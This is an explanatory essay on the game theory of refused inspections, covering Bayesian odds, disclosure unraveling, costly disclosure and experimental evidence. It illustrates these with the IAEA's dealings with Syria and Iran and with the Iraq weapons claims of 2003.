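# What a refused inspection reveals, in game theory and in practice

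## What does a refused inspection ask us to infer?

Many agreements give an outside body the right to check that a state or company is keeping its word by entering sites, taking samples, reading records or questioning staff. Arms-control treaties work this way, as does much ordinary regulation. When a party refuses inspection, observers tend to conclude that it has something to hide. Game theorists, who study how people choose when the outcome also depends on what others choose, have worked out when that conclusion follows.

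Syria and Iraq both obstructed inspectors, but investigators later found very different things in the two countries. Syria stonewalled the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, over a building that Israel bombed in 2007. After the Assad government fell, the agency confirmed that there were about 73 tonnes of uranium metal in the country and that Syria had pursued a reactor project it never declared, as Murphy reported in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (2026). Arms Control Today's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims* reports that Charles Duelfer, the CIA's adviser on the weapons search in Iraq, told the Senate after the American invasion of 2003 that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological stockpiles and ended its nuclear weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War.

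Two months before that invasion, Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, argued that Iraq's behaviour showed its guilt. Countries that decide to disarm, Rice (2003) wrote in *Why We Know Iraq is Lying*, lead inspectors to the weapons sites and answer questions before anyone asks them. She concluded that Iraq, which was doing nothing of the kind, was proving itself "a nation with something to hide". She was wrong about the stockpiles, but the argument isn't silly, and it would have given the right answer about Syria. It assumes that innocent countries let inspectors in, and most of what follows depends on how often that is true.

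### Who knows what

A dispute over an inspection has four roles, though one body may fill more than one. The inspected party is the state or company that has to give access. The inspector carries out the inspection. The accuser alleges a violation or presses for the inspection, and the decider settles what happens next. In the Syrian case, the United States was the accuser, the IAEA was the inspector, and the IAEA's Board of Governors, a group of member states, was the decider. According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, inspectors report non-compliance to the agency's director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board must then report any non-compliance it finds to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

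It helps to distinguish the accuser, the inspector and the deciding body, because they hold different evidence and want different things. Hibbs (2011) recounts in *The IAEA and Syria* that Washington urged the director general, Yukiya Amano, to request a "special inspection" of Syria. Amano instead checked the American intelligence against public data, and agreed that the building had very likely been a reactor. Several non-aligned governments on the Board then objected that "very likely" was too weak a basis for a finding. Washington, Amano and these governments looked at much the same facts but disagreed about how much proof they needed.

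None of them knew the answer the way Syria's rulers did. Only the inspected party knows whether it is a violator, meaning a party that is breaking the agreement, or a compliant party. Everyone else has to infer this from what it does. This simplifies a little, because the people within a party rarely all know the same things. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported from Duelfer's findings that many senior Iraqi officers were unsure until late 2002 whether Iraq had the weapons.

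### The arithmetic of a refusal

An observer who sees a refusal should raise or lower a prior belief by an amount that Bayes' rule fixes. The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a violation are the probability that the party is a violator divided by the probability that it is compliant, so a probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then a single multiplication:

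posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of a violation before the refusal, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the rate at which violators refuse divided by the rate at which compliant parties refuse the same demand. The formula comes from dividing the number of violators who refuse by the number of compliant parties who refuse.

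If 20 of 100 parties are violators and 90% of violators refuse an inspection, there are 18 guilty refusers. If 10% of the 80 compliant parties also refuse, they add 8 innocent ones, and the probability that a randomly chosen refuser is a violator is 18 out of 26, or 69%. Violators are then 9 times as likely to refuse as compliant parties, which is a likelihood ratio of 9. If 40% of the compliant parties refuse instead, and violators refuse at the same rate as before, there are 32 innocent refusers. The likelihood ratio drops to 2.25, and the probability of guilt falls to 18 out of 50, or 36%.

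| Compliant parties that refuse | Refusers, guilty + innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a refuser is a violator | Chance that a party that opens up is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 + 0 | infinite | 100% | 2.4% |
| 10% | 18 + 8 | 9 | 69% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 18 + 32 | 2.25 | 36% | 4% |
| 90% | 18 + 72 | 1 | 20% | 20% |

The violators behave identically in every row, so the differences between rows, from certain guilt to no information at all, come entirely from the conduct of the innocent. Changing the violators' conduct has much less effect. If all 20 of them refused instead of 18, the 69% in the second row would rise only to 71%. It is therefore more useful to ask how often a party with nothing to hide would refuse than to ask whether a guilty party would, because the answer to the second question is nearly always yes. Accusers seldom ask the first question, but Rice did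 answer it in her column, with "practically never", which puts Iraq in the top row of the table.

The probability of guilt also depends on how likely a violation was before the refusal. If only 2 parties in 100 are violators and the likelihood ratio is still 9, a refuser is guilty with a probability of about 16%. The refusal is strong evidence by most standards, since it multiplies the odds of guilt by nine, but the refuser is still much more likely to be innocent. Two observers can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is and disagree about guilt because they began with different suspicions.

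### Why the refusal rates move

So far we have treated the 10% and the 40% as fixed, like the error rate of a medical test, which doesn't depend on how the doctor reads the result. But an inspected party considers how others will read a refusal when it decides whether to refuse, so these percentages can change with that reading.

Suppose that 10% of compliant parties refuse, so that 18 refusers are guilty and 8 are innocent, and that observers punish every refuser because the probability of guilt is 69%. If 4 of the innocent refusers decide that the punishment would harm them more than revealing their secrets, and let the inspectors in, the probability of guilt among the remaining refusers rises to 82%. The punishment then looks better justified, and observers may well increase it. Ignoring refusals can also reinforce itself, because compliant parties then have no reason to give up anything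 to avoid refusing. More of them refuse, which makes ignoring refusals look more reasonable. Punishment also changes what violators do. If 8 of the 18 guilty refusers respond to it by letting the inspectors in and hoping they miss the evidence, the 82% falls back to 71%.

Game theorists deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pattern of conduct and belief in which no party could do better by changing only its own choice, and observers' beliefs match what violators and compliant parties actually do. The theorist then has to work out the refusal rates from what each side stands to gain and lose before applying Bayes' rule.

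Equilibria differ in how much an observer can learn from them. In separation, violators refuse and compliant parties do not, so a refusal identifies a violator. In pooling, both act alike. If everybody refuses, a refusal leaves the 20% unchanged. If everybody opens up, including violators who expect to get away with it, the rule gives no answer for a refusal because it would have to divide zero by zero, and the theorist must add an assumption about who would refuse. Partial pooling lies between these, with some compliant parties acting like violators and others not. The two middle rows of the table are cases of it, and most real disputes probably are too.

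Rice's argument amounts to a claim that innocent and guilty states behave differently enough to be told apart. Helfstein (2009), in *Cooperation, Signals, and Sanctions*, treats a version of that claim as the traditional view of nuclear inspections, in which compliant states let inspectors in to prove their innocence and proliferating states impede them. He tested it with a model in which states choose how much to cooperate, and even innocent states lose opportunities or secrets through an effective inspection. In the model, the two kinds of state separate in this way only when proliferation is likely to begin with and punishment is moderate. Light punishment doesn't produce separation because it gives a compliant state little reason to give up a secret to clear its name. Very heavy punishment plausibly prevents it by driving violators to feign cooperation. Helfstein also compared the model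 with historical cases and found support for it. The model depends on its assumptions about what states lose through inspection, but it is enough to show that "the innocent cooperate" holds only under certain conditions, and that anyone who relies on it needs to argue that those conditions are met.

### Believing, punishing and not knowing

People who say that a state "refused inspection, so it is in violation" may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse. They may mean that the state probably did what its accuser alleges, that refusing is itself an offence whatever an inspection would have found, or only that the inspectors could not check the allegation.

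Nuclear safeguards law distinguishes refusing an inspection from diverting nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections to verify that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Carlson grants that a state that refuses to cooperate may well be trying to conceal diversion, and adds that the refusal will probably prevent the agency from ever finding out. But the agency's Board doesn't need to find out, because frustrating the inspections is a serious enough breach of the agreement to justify a finding of non-compliance by itself. Paragraph 19 of the model agreement also lets the Board report a state when the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The negotiators wanted that clause because they expected that proof of diversion would seldom be available. In return, the Board must give the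 state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

Two resolutions of the IAEA's Board treat a state's failure to cooperate differently. In *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), the Board found Syria in breach over an undeclared reactor and its failure to hand over design information. The Board noted Syria's refusal to cooperate "with serious concern", but did not list it as the breach. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalled its finding of a year earlier that Iran's many failures to cooperate over undeclared material and sites themselves constitute non-compliance. It separately repeated that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, but did not find that Iran had diverted anything.

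That last gap is easy to miss. By September 2026, inspectors had still not returned to the Iranian nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025, and Murphy reported that it was unclear how much remained of the 440.9 kg of uranium that Iran had enriched to as much as 60%. The agency called its lack of information and access "a matter of proliferation concern". That describes what the inspectors know, and it would be just as true if every kilogram were under the rubble. A headline saying that Iran was in breach of its safeguards agreement would be accurate, but it would leave open whether any of the uranium had gone towards a weapon.

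Each of the three claims needs its own justification. Belief in a violation requires the likelihood ratio and the prior. Carlson gives the usual standard of proof in international fact-finding as the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. On that standard, and with no other evidence, a decider in the running example could infer a violation from a refusal if 10% of compliant parties refuse (a 69% probability of violation) but not if 40% do (36%). To punish the refusal as a breach, the decider does not need this calculation, but must establish that the party had a duty to cooperate and no good excuse for refusing. If 40% of compliant parties refuse, 32 of the 50 refusers are innocent of the underlying violation, but all 50 may still have broken that duty. The safeguards agreements allow for excuses. Carlson mentions a major safety problem at a site, in which case the state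 and the agency must promptly arrange for the inspectors to do their work despite the restriction. He reserves "refusal of cooperation" for states that make no good-faith effort to find an alternative. An inability to verify is the easiest claim to support, because the inspector only has to report what it could not see.

The claims do affect one another, however, because a penalty for refusal changes who refuses, even though it isn't evidence of guilt. If a decider reliably punishes refusals as breaches, compliant parties that can admit inspectors have more reason to do so. The remaining refusals then become better evidence of a violation, unless violators start admitting inspectors too.

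## Why does theory treat silence as an admission?

Rice's argument works only if innocent states almost always let inspectors in. Between 1978 and 1986, a few economists worked out when to expect this. They were writing about job applicants, takeover bids and salesmen, not weapons, but the problem is much the same. One side knows the truth and can either prove it or stay silent, and the other side must decide what the silence means.

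The argument started from markets where buyers can't tell good products from bad. Buyers offer a price that suits average quality, which is too low for anyone selling something better, so the owners of good used cars keep them and the market fills up with bad ones. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if the better sellers can get a certificate of quality instead of leaving. The best sellers get one first. That lowers the average quality of those without a certificate, which gives the next best a reason to get one too. Viscusi wrote that certification "unravels from the top down", and economists now call this reasoning unraveling.

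### Five grades

Suppose an inspected party has one of five grades, each equally likely. Grade 5 is full compliance, grade 1 is the worst violation under consideration, and the grades between them are lesser lapses, such as late reports or an undeclared laboratory. The party knows its grade and can either prove it or stay silent. It wants observers to think as well of it as possible. If it stays silent, observers estimate its grade as the average among parties that would choose silence.

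If every party stayed silent, that average would be 3, so a party with grade 4 or 5 would do better by proving its grade. Once those parties disclose, only parties with grades 1, 2 and 3 are still silent. Their average is 2, so a party with grade 3 now has a reason to disclose as well.

| Step | Grades still silent | What observers take silence to mean | Grades that now gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
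| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | none |

These are steps in an argument, so a party that can follow it discloses at once, and observers who can follow it immediately read silence as grade 1. The argument continues down to grade 1 because the best member of any silent group with mixed grades is above the group's average and would gain by disclosing. Only grade 1 has nothing to gain, since its reputation is the same whether it discloses or stays silent.

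Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same result without the steps. His salesman may conceal any of his data about a product but may not misreport it. He can always get what the product is worth by disclosing everything, so in equilibrium no buyer ever underestimates a product. Rational buyers are also right on average, so any overestimates would have to be balanced by underestimates. Since there are no underestimates, there can't be any overestimates either. In the five-grade example, the true grades average 3, so the observers' estimates must also average 3. If no estimate is below the true grade, none can be above it. Milgrom described the buyer's attitude as one of "extreme skepticism".

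The same reasoning applies to partial answers. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller whose boxes hold between zero and 100 apples. A seller who announces "at least six apples" must have exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Buyers therefore assume the worst that the seller's statement allows. By this logic, an inspected party that opens three of its five buildings should expect observers to assume the worst about the other two.

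Grossman presented his result as a generalisation of one published a year earlier in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980). With many competing sellers, it is fairly obvious that the good ones will set themselves apart. Grossman showed that a monopolist also has to disclose, even if its customers have never dealt with it before and never will again. Customers need no record of how often honest sellers keep quiet, because they can work it out from what an honest seller stands to gain. This matters for inspections because most disputes also concern a single state with no obvious comparison group. Unraveling implies that the share of compliant parties that refuse, which was hard to estimate in the last section, is zero.

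With only two grades, compliant and violating, the argument takes one step. In the running example, observers see a 20% chance that a silent party is a violator, and a compliant party can reduce that to zero by accepting inspection. All compliant parties therefore do so, and every refuser is a violator. With five grades, observers draw a harsher conclusion, that a silent party has done the worst thing possible. A state that had filed some reports late would hurry to admit it, because otherwise everyone would suspect a bomb. Readers who find that hard to believe of any government have good reason to examine the assumptions.

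Grossman asked whether a law requiring sellers to disclose achieves anything that a law against lying does not. If unraveling works, the disclosure law adds nothing. By the same reasoning, an arms control treaty would have to ban false declarations but would not need a right to inspect, since every compliant state would invite the inspectors in anyway. The governments that negotiated nuclear safeguards did not rely on such invitations, and gave the IAEA a right of access.

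### What the result depends on

The argument needs six things to be true. The table sets out each of them for Grossman's apple seller and then for an inspection.

| Assumption | For the apple seller | For an inspected party |
|---|---|---|
| The party has the proof, and observers know it | Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples | The party can show that it complied, and observers know that it can |
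| Nobody can fake the proof | The buyer can count the apples at home | Inspectors see through doctored records and find any violation that exists |
| Showing the proof is free | A label costs nothing | Access gives away no military or commercial secrets |
| Everyone wants the same reputation | Every seller wants buyers to expect more apples | No party gains by seeming to have a forbidden weapon |
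| Observers are sceptical | Buyers wonder why a box has no label | Observers work out who would refuse, and assume the worst |
| Proof brings its reward | Buyers pay more for a fuller box | A party that proves its compliance escapes punishment |

In inspections, the third assumption probably fails most often. Grossman restricted his main result to disclosures that cost almost nothing to make and to check, such as the weight of a diamond. A tour of a missile base doesn't meet that condition, and even a small cost can stop the chain partway, as the next section shows.

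The first assumption comes a close second, and Milgrom acknowledged that it was a strong one. In his model the buyer can verify both facts about the product and the salesman's statement "I have reported everything I know", and so can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Milgrom mentioned the case in which nobody knows how much data the salesman has, but left it for others to analyze. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* analyzes this case with a seller whose quality test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result stays silent, and buyers can't distinguish this from the silence of a seller whose test was inconclusive. Some information stays hidden in every equilibrium of that kind. Grossman gave the example of a doctor who knows that he is the best in existence but has no affordable way to prove it to a patient.

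Whether an inspected party can prove its innocence depends a good deal on the accusation. A state accused of running a reactor in a particular building can open that building, but opening any one site wouldn't clear a state accused of hiding something somewhere on its territory. *Disclosure* (Loewenstein, Sunstein and Golman, 2014) distinguishes claims that a third party can check, such as a restaurant's calorie counts, from those it can't, such as a doctor's opinion that a patient would suit a clinical trial. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't check what a government intends to do with it.

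The second assumption also fails, since inspections miss things. Suppose that inspectors catch 70% of violators and never accuse a compliant party. If all 100 parties in the running example open up, the inspectors catch 14 of the 20 violators and give the other 86 parties a clean report. Six of those 86 are violators, so a clean report cuts suspicion from 20% to 7%, and a compliant party still gains from opening up. But a violator who would be presumed guilty for refusing now has a 30% chance of passing, and would open up as well unless getting caught is worse than being presumed guilty. Weak inspections therefore make violators less likely to refuse, without leading compliant parties to refuse, and they make a clean report weaker evidence of compliance.

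Inspectors also cannot look at everything. Milgrom analysed a version of his game in which the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's many pieces of data. In equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a state has ten sites and the inspectors have time for three. If the state picks the three, the inspectors see its cleanest sites and learn only that the other seven are no cleaner. The state's silence about those seven cannot usefully be treated as a refusal, because even a fully compliant state would have to leave seven out. If the inspectors pick the sites, the state no longer has this excuse, and observers can interpret a decision to turn inspectors away from one of the three.

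The sixth assumption can fail because of the audience rather than the party. Milgrom pointed out that his game has another equilibrium, in which the buyer ignores whatever the salesman reports and the salesman, knowing this, reports nothing useful. He set it aside as unnatural because a buyer who wants a good deal wouldn't ignore precise and relevant facts. That seems right for somebody buying apples, but less obviously so for an accuser that has already settled on a policy. If exonerating evidence would change nothing, compliant parties and violators have equally little reason to produce it, and we can't infer anything about either from their silence.

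A state may also stay silent because it wants a rival to think it is dangerous. This motive is probably less common than secrecy or a lack of proof, but it removes any reason for the state to prove that it is harmless.

Grossman found that someone who can't prove quality can offer a bet instead. A lawyer who can't demonstrate his skill can ask for $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. In Grossman's model, every seller ends up offering a full warranty, and buyers assume that a seller who offers less is hiding poor quality. An inspected party could try something similar by agreeing in advance to severe penalties for any violation discovered later. But a warranty has to cover an event that both sides will be able to see, like a car breaking down, and a well-hidden weapons programme may never come to light. A party that doesn't expect to be caught therefore risks little by agreeing to the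 penalties.

The fifth assumption, scepticism, requires observers to be well informed as well as suspicious. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a single interested party may be enough to bring out the truth when the decision-maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and about what the party wants. A decision-maker without those advantages may still learn the truth if several parties with sufficiently opposed interests compete to persuade it, since each has reason to disclose what the others leave out. A small country on the IAEA's Board with no satellites of its own is roughly in this position, and in the Syrian case it could hear from both Syria and the United States. But the result applies to information that the decision-maker can verify, and an accuser often wants to protect its intelligence sources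 as much as an inspected party wants to protect its secrets. It therefore mattered that Amano checked the American claims against public data.

### Do people read silence this way?

An experimenter can make most of these assumptions true by design. The computer gives one player a fact, lets the player report it for free, and prevents lying. The experiment then tests whether players reason as the theory assumes, which is the part of the theory that looked most secure on paper.

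Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey (1989), in *Theories and Tests of "Blind Bidding" in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, ran one of the first tests of this theory. They based it on film distribution, where studios sometimes sold cinemas the right to show a film before anyone had seen it. Sellers in the experiment knew what an item was worth and could either reveal this or auction the item blind. In early rounds, some buyers paid too much for blind items. In later rounds, the players moved towards the theory's prediction, with sellers revealing all but the worst items and buyers bidding accordingly.

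Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a game much like the five-grade example above. A sender learns a whole number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. A receiver then guesses the number. The receiver earns more for an accurate guess and the sender earns more for a high one, so a sender with a low number would like to say nothing and have the receiver guess high.

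*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, in its 2015 working-paper version, reports an experiment in which senders disclosed good numbers and withheld bad ones, but disclosed less often than the equilibrium predicts. The experimenters also asked the players what they believed, and the answers showed that the mistake was the receivers'. Without repeated feedback, many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld numbers were, though their guesses fitted their own stated beliefs. What senders withheld depended closely on how they thought receivers would react, and on average they were right about this.

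A little generosity from receivers is enough to break the chain. Suppose receivers read silence as 2.5. Senders with a 3, 4 or 5 disclose, and those with a 1 or 2 keep quiet. The hidden numbers then average 1.5, so receivers guess a full point too high. If they read silence as 3.5, senders with a 3 also keep quiet, the hidden numbers average 2, and the error grows to 1.5 points. The receivers' mistake leads senders with middling numbers to keep quiet too, so silence is a less bad sign than the theory predicts, though still a worse one than the receivers think.

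Hagenbach and Perez-Richet tested a different link, the assumption that every party wants the same reputation. *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* describes each game by a graph of the sender's incentives. Each point is a possible kind of sender, and an arrow runs from one to another if the first would like the receiver to mistake it for the second. In the five-grade example, the arrows all run towards higher grades. In other games they form a loop, so that a weak sender wants to pass for strong and a strong one for weak. A sceptical receiver then has no worst case to assume. Senders whose interests matched the receiver's disclosed everything, while the others used vague messages. Receivers did better in the games without loops, and senders did better in the games with them. That fits the theory's caveat about parties that want to seem dangerous, although Hagenbach and Perez-Richet found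 that a model without equilibrium reasoning largely accounted for the players' behaviour.

Newer experiments let the sender choose which of several facts to disclose, which is closer to an inspection. In *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders who could disclose two attributes instead of one revealed more unfavourable information because they expected receivers to judge an undisclosed attribute more harshly, particularly when the other was disclosed. Receivers did not judge it more harshly, and they failed to see that a sender's silence about one attribute was related to what the sender had said about the other.

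*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a sender chooses which pieces of verifiable evidence to show. Its design separates hiding evidence altogether from showing only the flattering part. The results matched the direction of the main predictions and pointed to selection as a greater concern than concealment. This suggests that a verification agency should examine what a party chooses to show as closely as what it refuses to show. A party that shows a great deal, all of its own choosing, may leave observers worse informed than they realise without ever refusing an inspection.

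### Films and salad dressing

Laboratory games are short and the stakes are small, but film studios face a similar choice when they decide whether to let critics see a film before its release. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012), in *To Review or Not to Review?*, examined 1,303 widely released films. Those withheld from critics earned more at the American box office than comparable films that critics had seen in advance. There was no such gain abroad or in DVD sales, which came after the reviews were out. If audiences reasoned as Milgrom's buyers do, withholding a film would gain a studio nothing, because people would assume the film was bad. Audiences behaved in a way consistent with one or two steps of strategic thinking, which in the five-grade example would stop the chain near its start.

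Yet studios let critics see most films in advance. If keeping critics away was profitable, more studios should have done it. They probably overestimated how suspicious audiences were. The senders with two attributes made the same mistake, disclosing bad news because they expected more scepticism than there was.

Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, studied salad dressings before and after American law made nutrition labels compulsory in the 1990s. Before the law, all the low-fat dressings carried a label and most of the fattier ones did not, much as unraveling predicts. But the unraveling was incomplete, because the unlabelled dressings still differed a good deal in fat content. When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost sales. Evidently many shoppers had not already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles, since they would then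 have learned nothing from the new labels.

In practice, the theory seems to hold for parties with very good news, who do disclose it. But parties with middling news stay silent along with those with bad news, and the audience underestimates how bad the silent group's news is on average.

### What experience changes

Feedback helps people learn to be sceptical of silence. Buyers in the blind auctions learned over the rounds what a blind item was usually worth, and Jin and colleagues found too little scepticism specifically where receivers did not get repeated feedback. A buyer who pays for a blind item and finds out at once that it is worthless can learn to distrust silence without following Milgrom's proof. A filmgoer who sits through a bad film may never find out that the studio had kept it from critics, and so can't connect the film's quality with the studio's silence. A VoxEU column on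 voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means, which could make up for missing feedback.

Intelligence services get little useful feedback. They see few refusals, the cases differ, and the truth comes out late, if at all. In both Syria and Iraq, it came out only after the government had fallen. It may never come out in cases that end without an invasion or a change of regime, so even a service that keeps careful records is learning from an unrepresentative sample.

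In other ways analysts are better placed than students. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research in which people took advice from conflicted sources at face value, apparently without noticing the conflict. An intelligence service is very unlikely to overlook a hostile government's reasons to conceal things. It also has months to think, analysts who disagree with one another, and its own sources. And it probably expects more blame for missing a weapon than for suspecting one that isn't there, which pushes it toward reading silence with suspicion, the opposite of a filmgoer's tendency. The finding that people trust silence too much is therefore a poor guide to how a professional accuser will err.

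In these experiments the sender always has the number and can always report it for free, so a receiver is right to assume the worst, and more scepticism generally brings guesses closer to the truth. In an inspection, the same scepticism can lead observers to assume something worse than the truth, because the refuser may have a secret to protect or no proof to give. Unlike shoppers who buy unlabelled dressing, who reason too little, an analyst can follow all of the theory's reasoning correctly and still be wrong because the refuser doesn't satisfy its assumptions.

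The laboratory findings about senders carry over better. People decided what to withhold according to how suspicious they expected the audience to be, and there is no obvious reason why governments and companies would act differently. A refusal is therefore weak evidence when the audience is trusting, because parties with only mildly embarrassing news will also have refused. It should be much stronger evidence when the refusing party knows that everyone will assume the worst, because a compliant party that could easily clear itself would have done so.

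Iraq was in that position in early 2003. It faced an accuser that had announced its suspicions and was assembling an army. Under the theory, a government with no weapons stockpiles should have done everything it could to prove that it had none. Iraq's rulers may have misjudged the danger. If they didn't, one of the theory's other assumptions must have failed, and the first to check is that opening up to inspectors does a government no harm.

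## How does the inference weaken when disclosure is costly?

Accepting an inspection usually has drawbacks, even for a party with nothing to hide. Staff lose working time, competitors learn how a factory runs, and rival armed forces may learn what to target. These drawbacks can stop unraveling partway.

In the five-grade example, suppose that proving a grade costs a party the equivalent of 1.25 grades of reputation. If every party starts out silent, observers read silence as grade 3. A party with grade 5 would keep 3.75 after paying the cost, so it discloses. The average grade of the silent parties falls to 2.5, and a party with grade 4, which would keep 2.75, discloses too. The average is now 2, but a party with grade 3 would keep only 1.75 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as do the parties below it. An observer who follows Milgrom and assumes that silence means grade 1 would underrate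 the grade 3 party by two grades.

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) built models in which disclosure is costly. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, writes both models in a common form. The cost may be what a party pays to have its information verified, or what it loses when others use the information against it.

Suppose that quality can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and that disclosure costs c. Parties above some threshold T disclose and the rest stay silent. A party exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way, so what it keeps after disclosing equals the average quality of the silent parties. That average is halfway between 0 and T:

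T − c = T / 2, so T = 2c

With a cost of 0.1, a fifth of parties stay silent, and observers correctly value a silent party at 0.1. With a cost of 0.3, three fifths stay silent, and observers value them at 0.3. Once the cost reaches 0.5, nobody discloses, and silence leaves the observers' estimate at its initial 0.5. The silent share is twice the cost because each party that drops out raises the average value of the silent group, which makes silence more attractive to the party with the next higher value.

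Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure and that a government should subsidise sales without disclosure. The reason is clearest in the uniform case, where observers' estimates average 0.5 whatever the parties do, so disclosure only moves reputation between parties and uses up c each time. But Jovanovic warned that the result seemed to depend on special features of the model, especially the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality. Smith adds that society may gain from a disclosure that hurts the discloser, for instance when others can use what it reveals. This reservation is serious for arms control, where other states want the information in order to act on it.

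In these models, every party faces the same cost of disclosure, and observers know what it is. Silence still counts against a party, because every party that stays silent is worse than every party that discloses. A party with a perfect record therefore refuses only if everyone does. Inspections are different because two equally innocent parties can have very different secrets to protect.

### Twenty violators and eighty secrets

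In the running example, 20 of the 100 parties are violators, and we assume that violators always refuse. We set the harm of being considered certainly guilty at 1 and measure the harm of disclosure on the same scale, so a disclosure harm of 0.5 is half as bad as being presumed guilty. The penalty for refusal equals π, the posterior probability that a refuser is guilty, so a refuser whom observers think 30% likely to be guilty suffers a harm of 0.3. A compliant party refuses if disclosure would harm it by more than π.

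The compliant parties' costs are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum, C. The share of them that refuses is therefore 1 − π/C, or zero if π is at least as large as C. Bayes' rule requires that

π = 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × share of compliant parties that refuse)

This equation has π on both sides because suspicion and refusal rates depend on each other. If some compliant parties refuse, substituting for the share gives the quadratic equation π² − 1.25Cπ + 0.25C = 0. If none refuse, π is 1, which is a solution whenever C is at most 1.

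| Highest cost, C | Chance that a refuser is a violator, π | Compliant parties refusing, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 28% | 52 |
| 0.8 | 72% (unstable) | 8 |
| 0.8 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 22% | 71 |

When C is 0.5, every compliant party ends up opening up despite the costs. Suppose observers begin by ignoring refusals and leave their suspicion at 20%. The compliant parties with costs below 0.2 open up, which leaves 48 compliant refusers and raises the probability that a refuser is guilty to 29%. More compliant parties then open up, and the probability rises to 38% and then 51%, at which point even the party with the highest cost would rather open up. Rice's argument would hold here, even though most compliant parties have real secrets.

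When C is 2, half of the compliant parties would rather be presumed guilty than let inspectors in. Most of the others refuse too, because so many compliant parties refuse that a refusal raises suspicion of guilt only from 20% to 22%.

### Two readings of the same refusal

When C is 0.8, two different beliefs about refusal can each prove correct, even with the same parties, secrets and number of violators. If observers treat a refusal as proof of guilt, every compliant party opens up and only violators refuse. If they treat it as a weak sign, 52 compliant parties refuse alongside the 20 violators. In either case, observers who kept careful records for decades would find their belief confirmed.

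Suspicion of 72% also satisfies the equation, but it is unstable. If suspicion starts at 60%, 20 compliant parties refuse and the justified level of suspicion is 50%. At 50%, 30 of them refuse, and the level falls to 40% and keeps falling towards 28%. If suspicion starts at 75%, 5 compliant parties refuse, the level rises to 80%, and those 5 then accept inspection. A modest difference in initial suspicion can therefore decide how strongly a refusal suggests non-compliance.

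The five-grade example with a cost of 1.25 has the same property. If observers had begun by reading silence as 1.5, the party with grade 3 would have disclosed, because it would have kept 1.75. Only grades 1 and 2 would then have stayed silent, and their average is 1.5.

Both readings are possible whenever C lies between 0.64 and 1. If the secrets gradually lose value, C falls and the mild reading weakens slowly at first. At a C of 0.64, 30 compliant parties still refuse, and a refuser has a 40% probability of being guilty. Below 0.64, only the reading of certain guilt remains. Because C is measured relative to the harm of presumed guilt, increasing that harm by a little over 25% would have the same effect as lowering C from 0.8 to just below 0.64. This assumes that violators keep refusing however harmful presumed guilt becomes.

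The two readings arise because the penalty rises and falls with suspicion. Suppose a treaty instead imposed a fixed penalty of 0.5 on every refusal, and refusers suffered nothing else. With C at 0.8, 30 compliant parties would refuse and a refuser would have a 40% chance of being guilty, whatever anyone had believed beforehand. In practice, other governments could still add their own suspicions to a fixed penalty, but the outcome would depend less on those suspicions.

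### When costs are private

In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) treat the cost as a random amount that only the disclosing party knows. Several older theories are special cases of this model. If the cost is always zero, the result is unraveling. If it is the same positive amount for everybody, the result is the model of Jovanovic and Verrecchia. If it is zero for some parties and infinite for others, the model describes parties that sometimes have no evidence to show. The observer makes the same calculation in the last two cases, because a party adds one innocent refuser whether it is protecting a secret or has no proof.

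Bertomeu and colleagues show that full disclosure is possible even when disclosure is costly, contrary to a common claim. If the worst possible value is set at zero, an equilibrium in which everyone discloses exists if and only if the cost never exceeds the value disclosed. The uniform example fails this test because the cost of 0.1 exceeds the value of, for instance, a party with quality 0.05. The two-type example passes if C is no more than 1, because every compliant party gains one point by escaping a presumption of guilt.

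Full disclosure can also still occur when silence might conceal something extremely bad. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example with a Laplace distribution, in which extreme values are relatively common. For any party in the bottom half, those who are worse are on average exactly one unit worse. A party that stays silent and is judged as the average of that worse group therefore loses one unit, and no equilibrium with partial disclosure exists if disclosure costs less than that. A suspected bomb programme might fit this pattern better than late paperwork does, though nobody knows the true distribution of violations.

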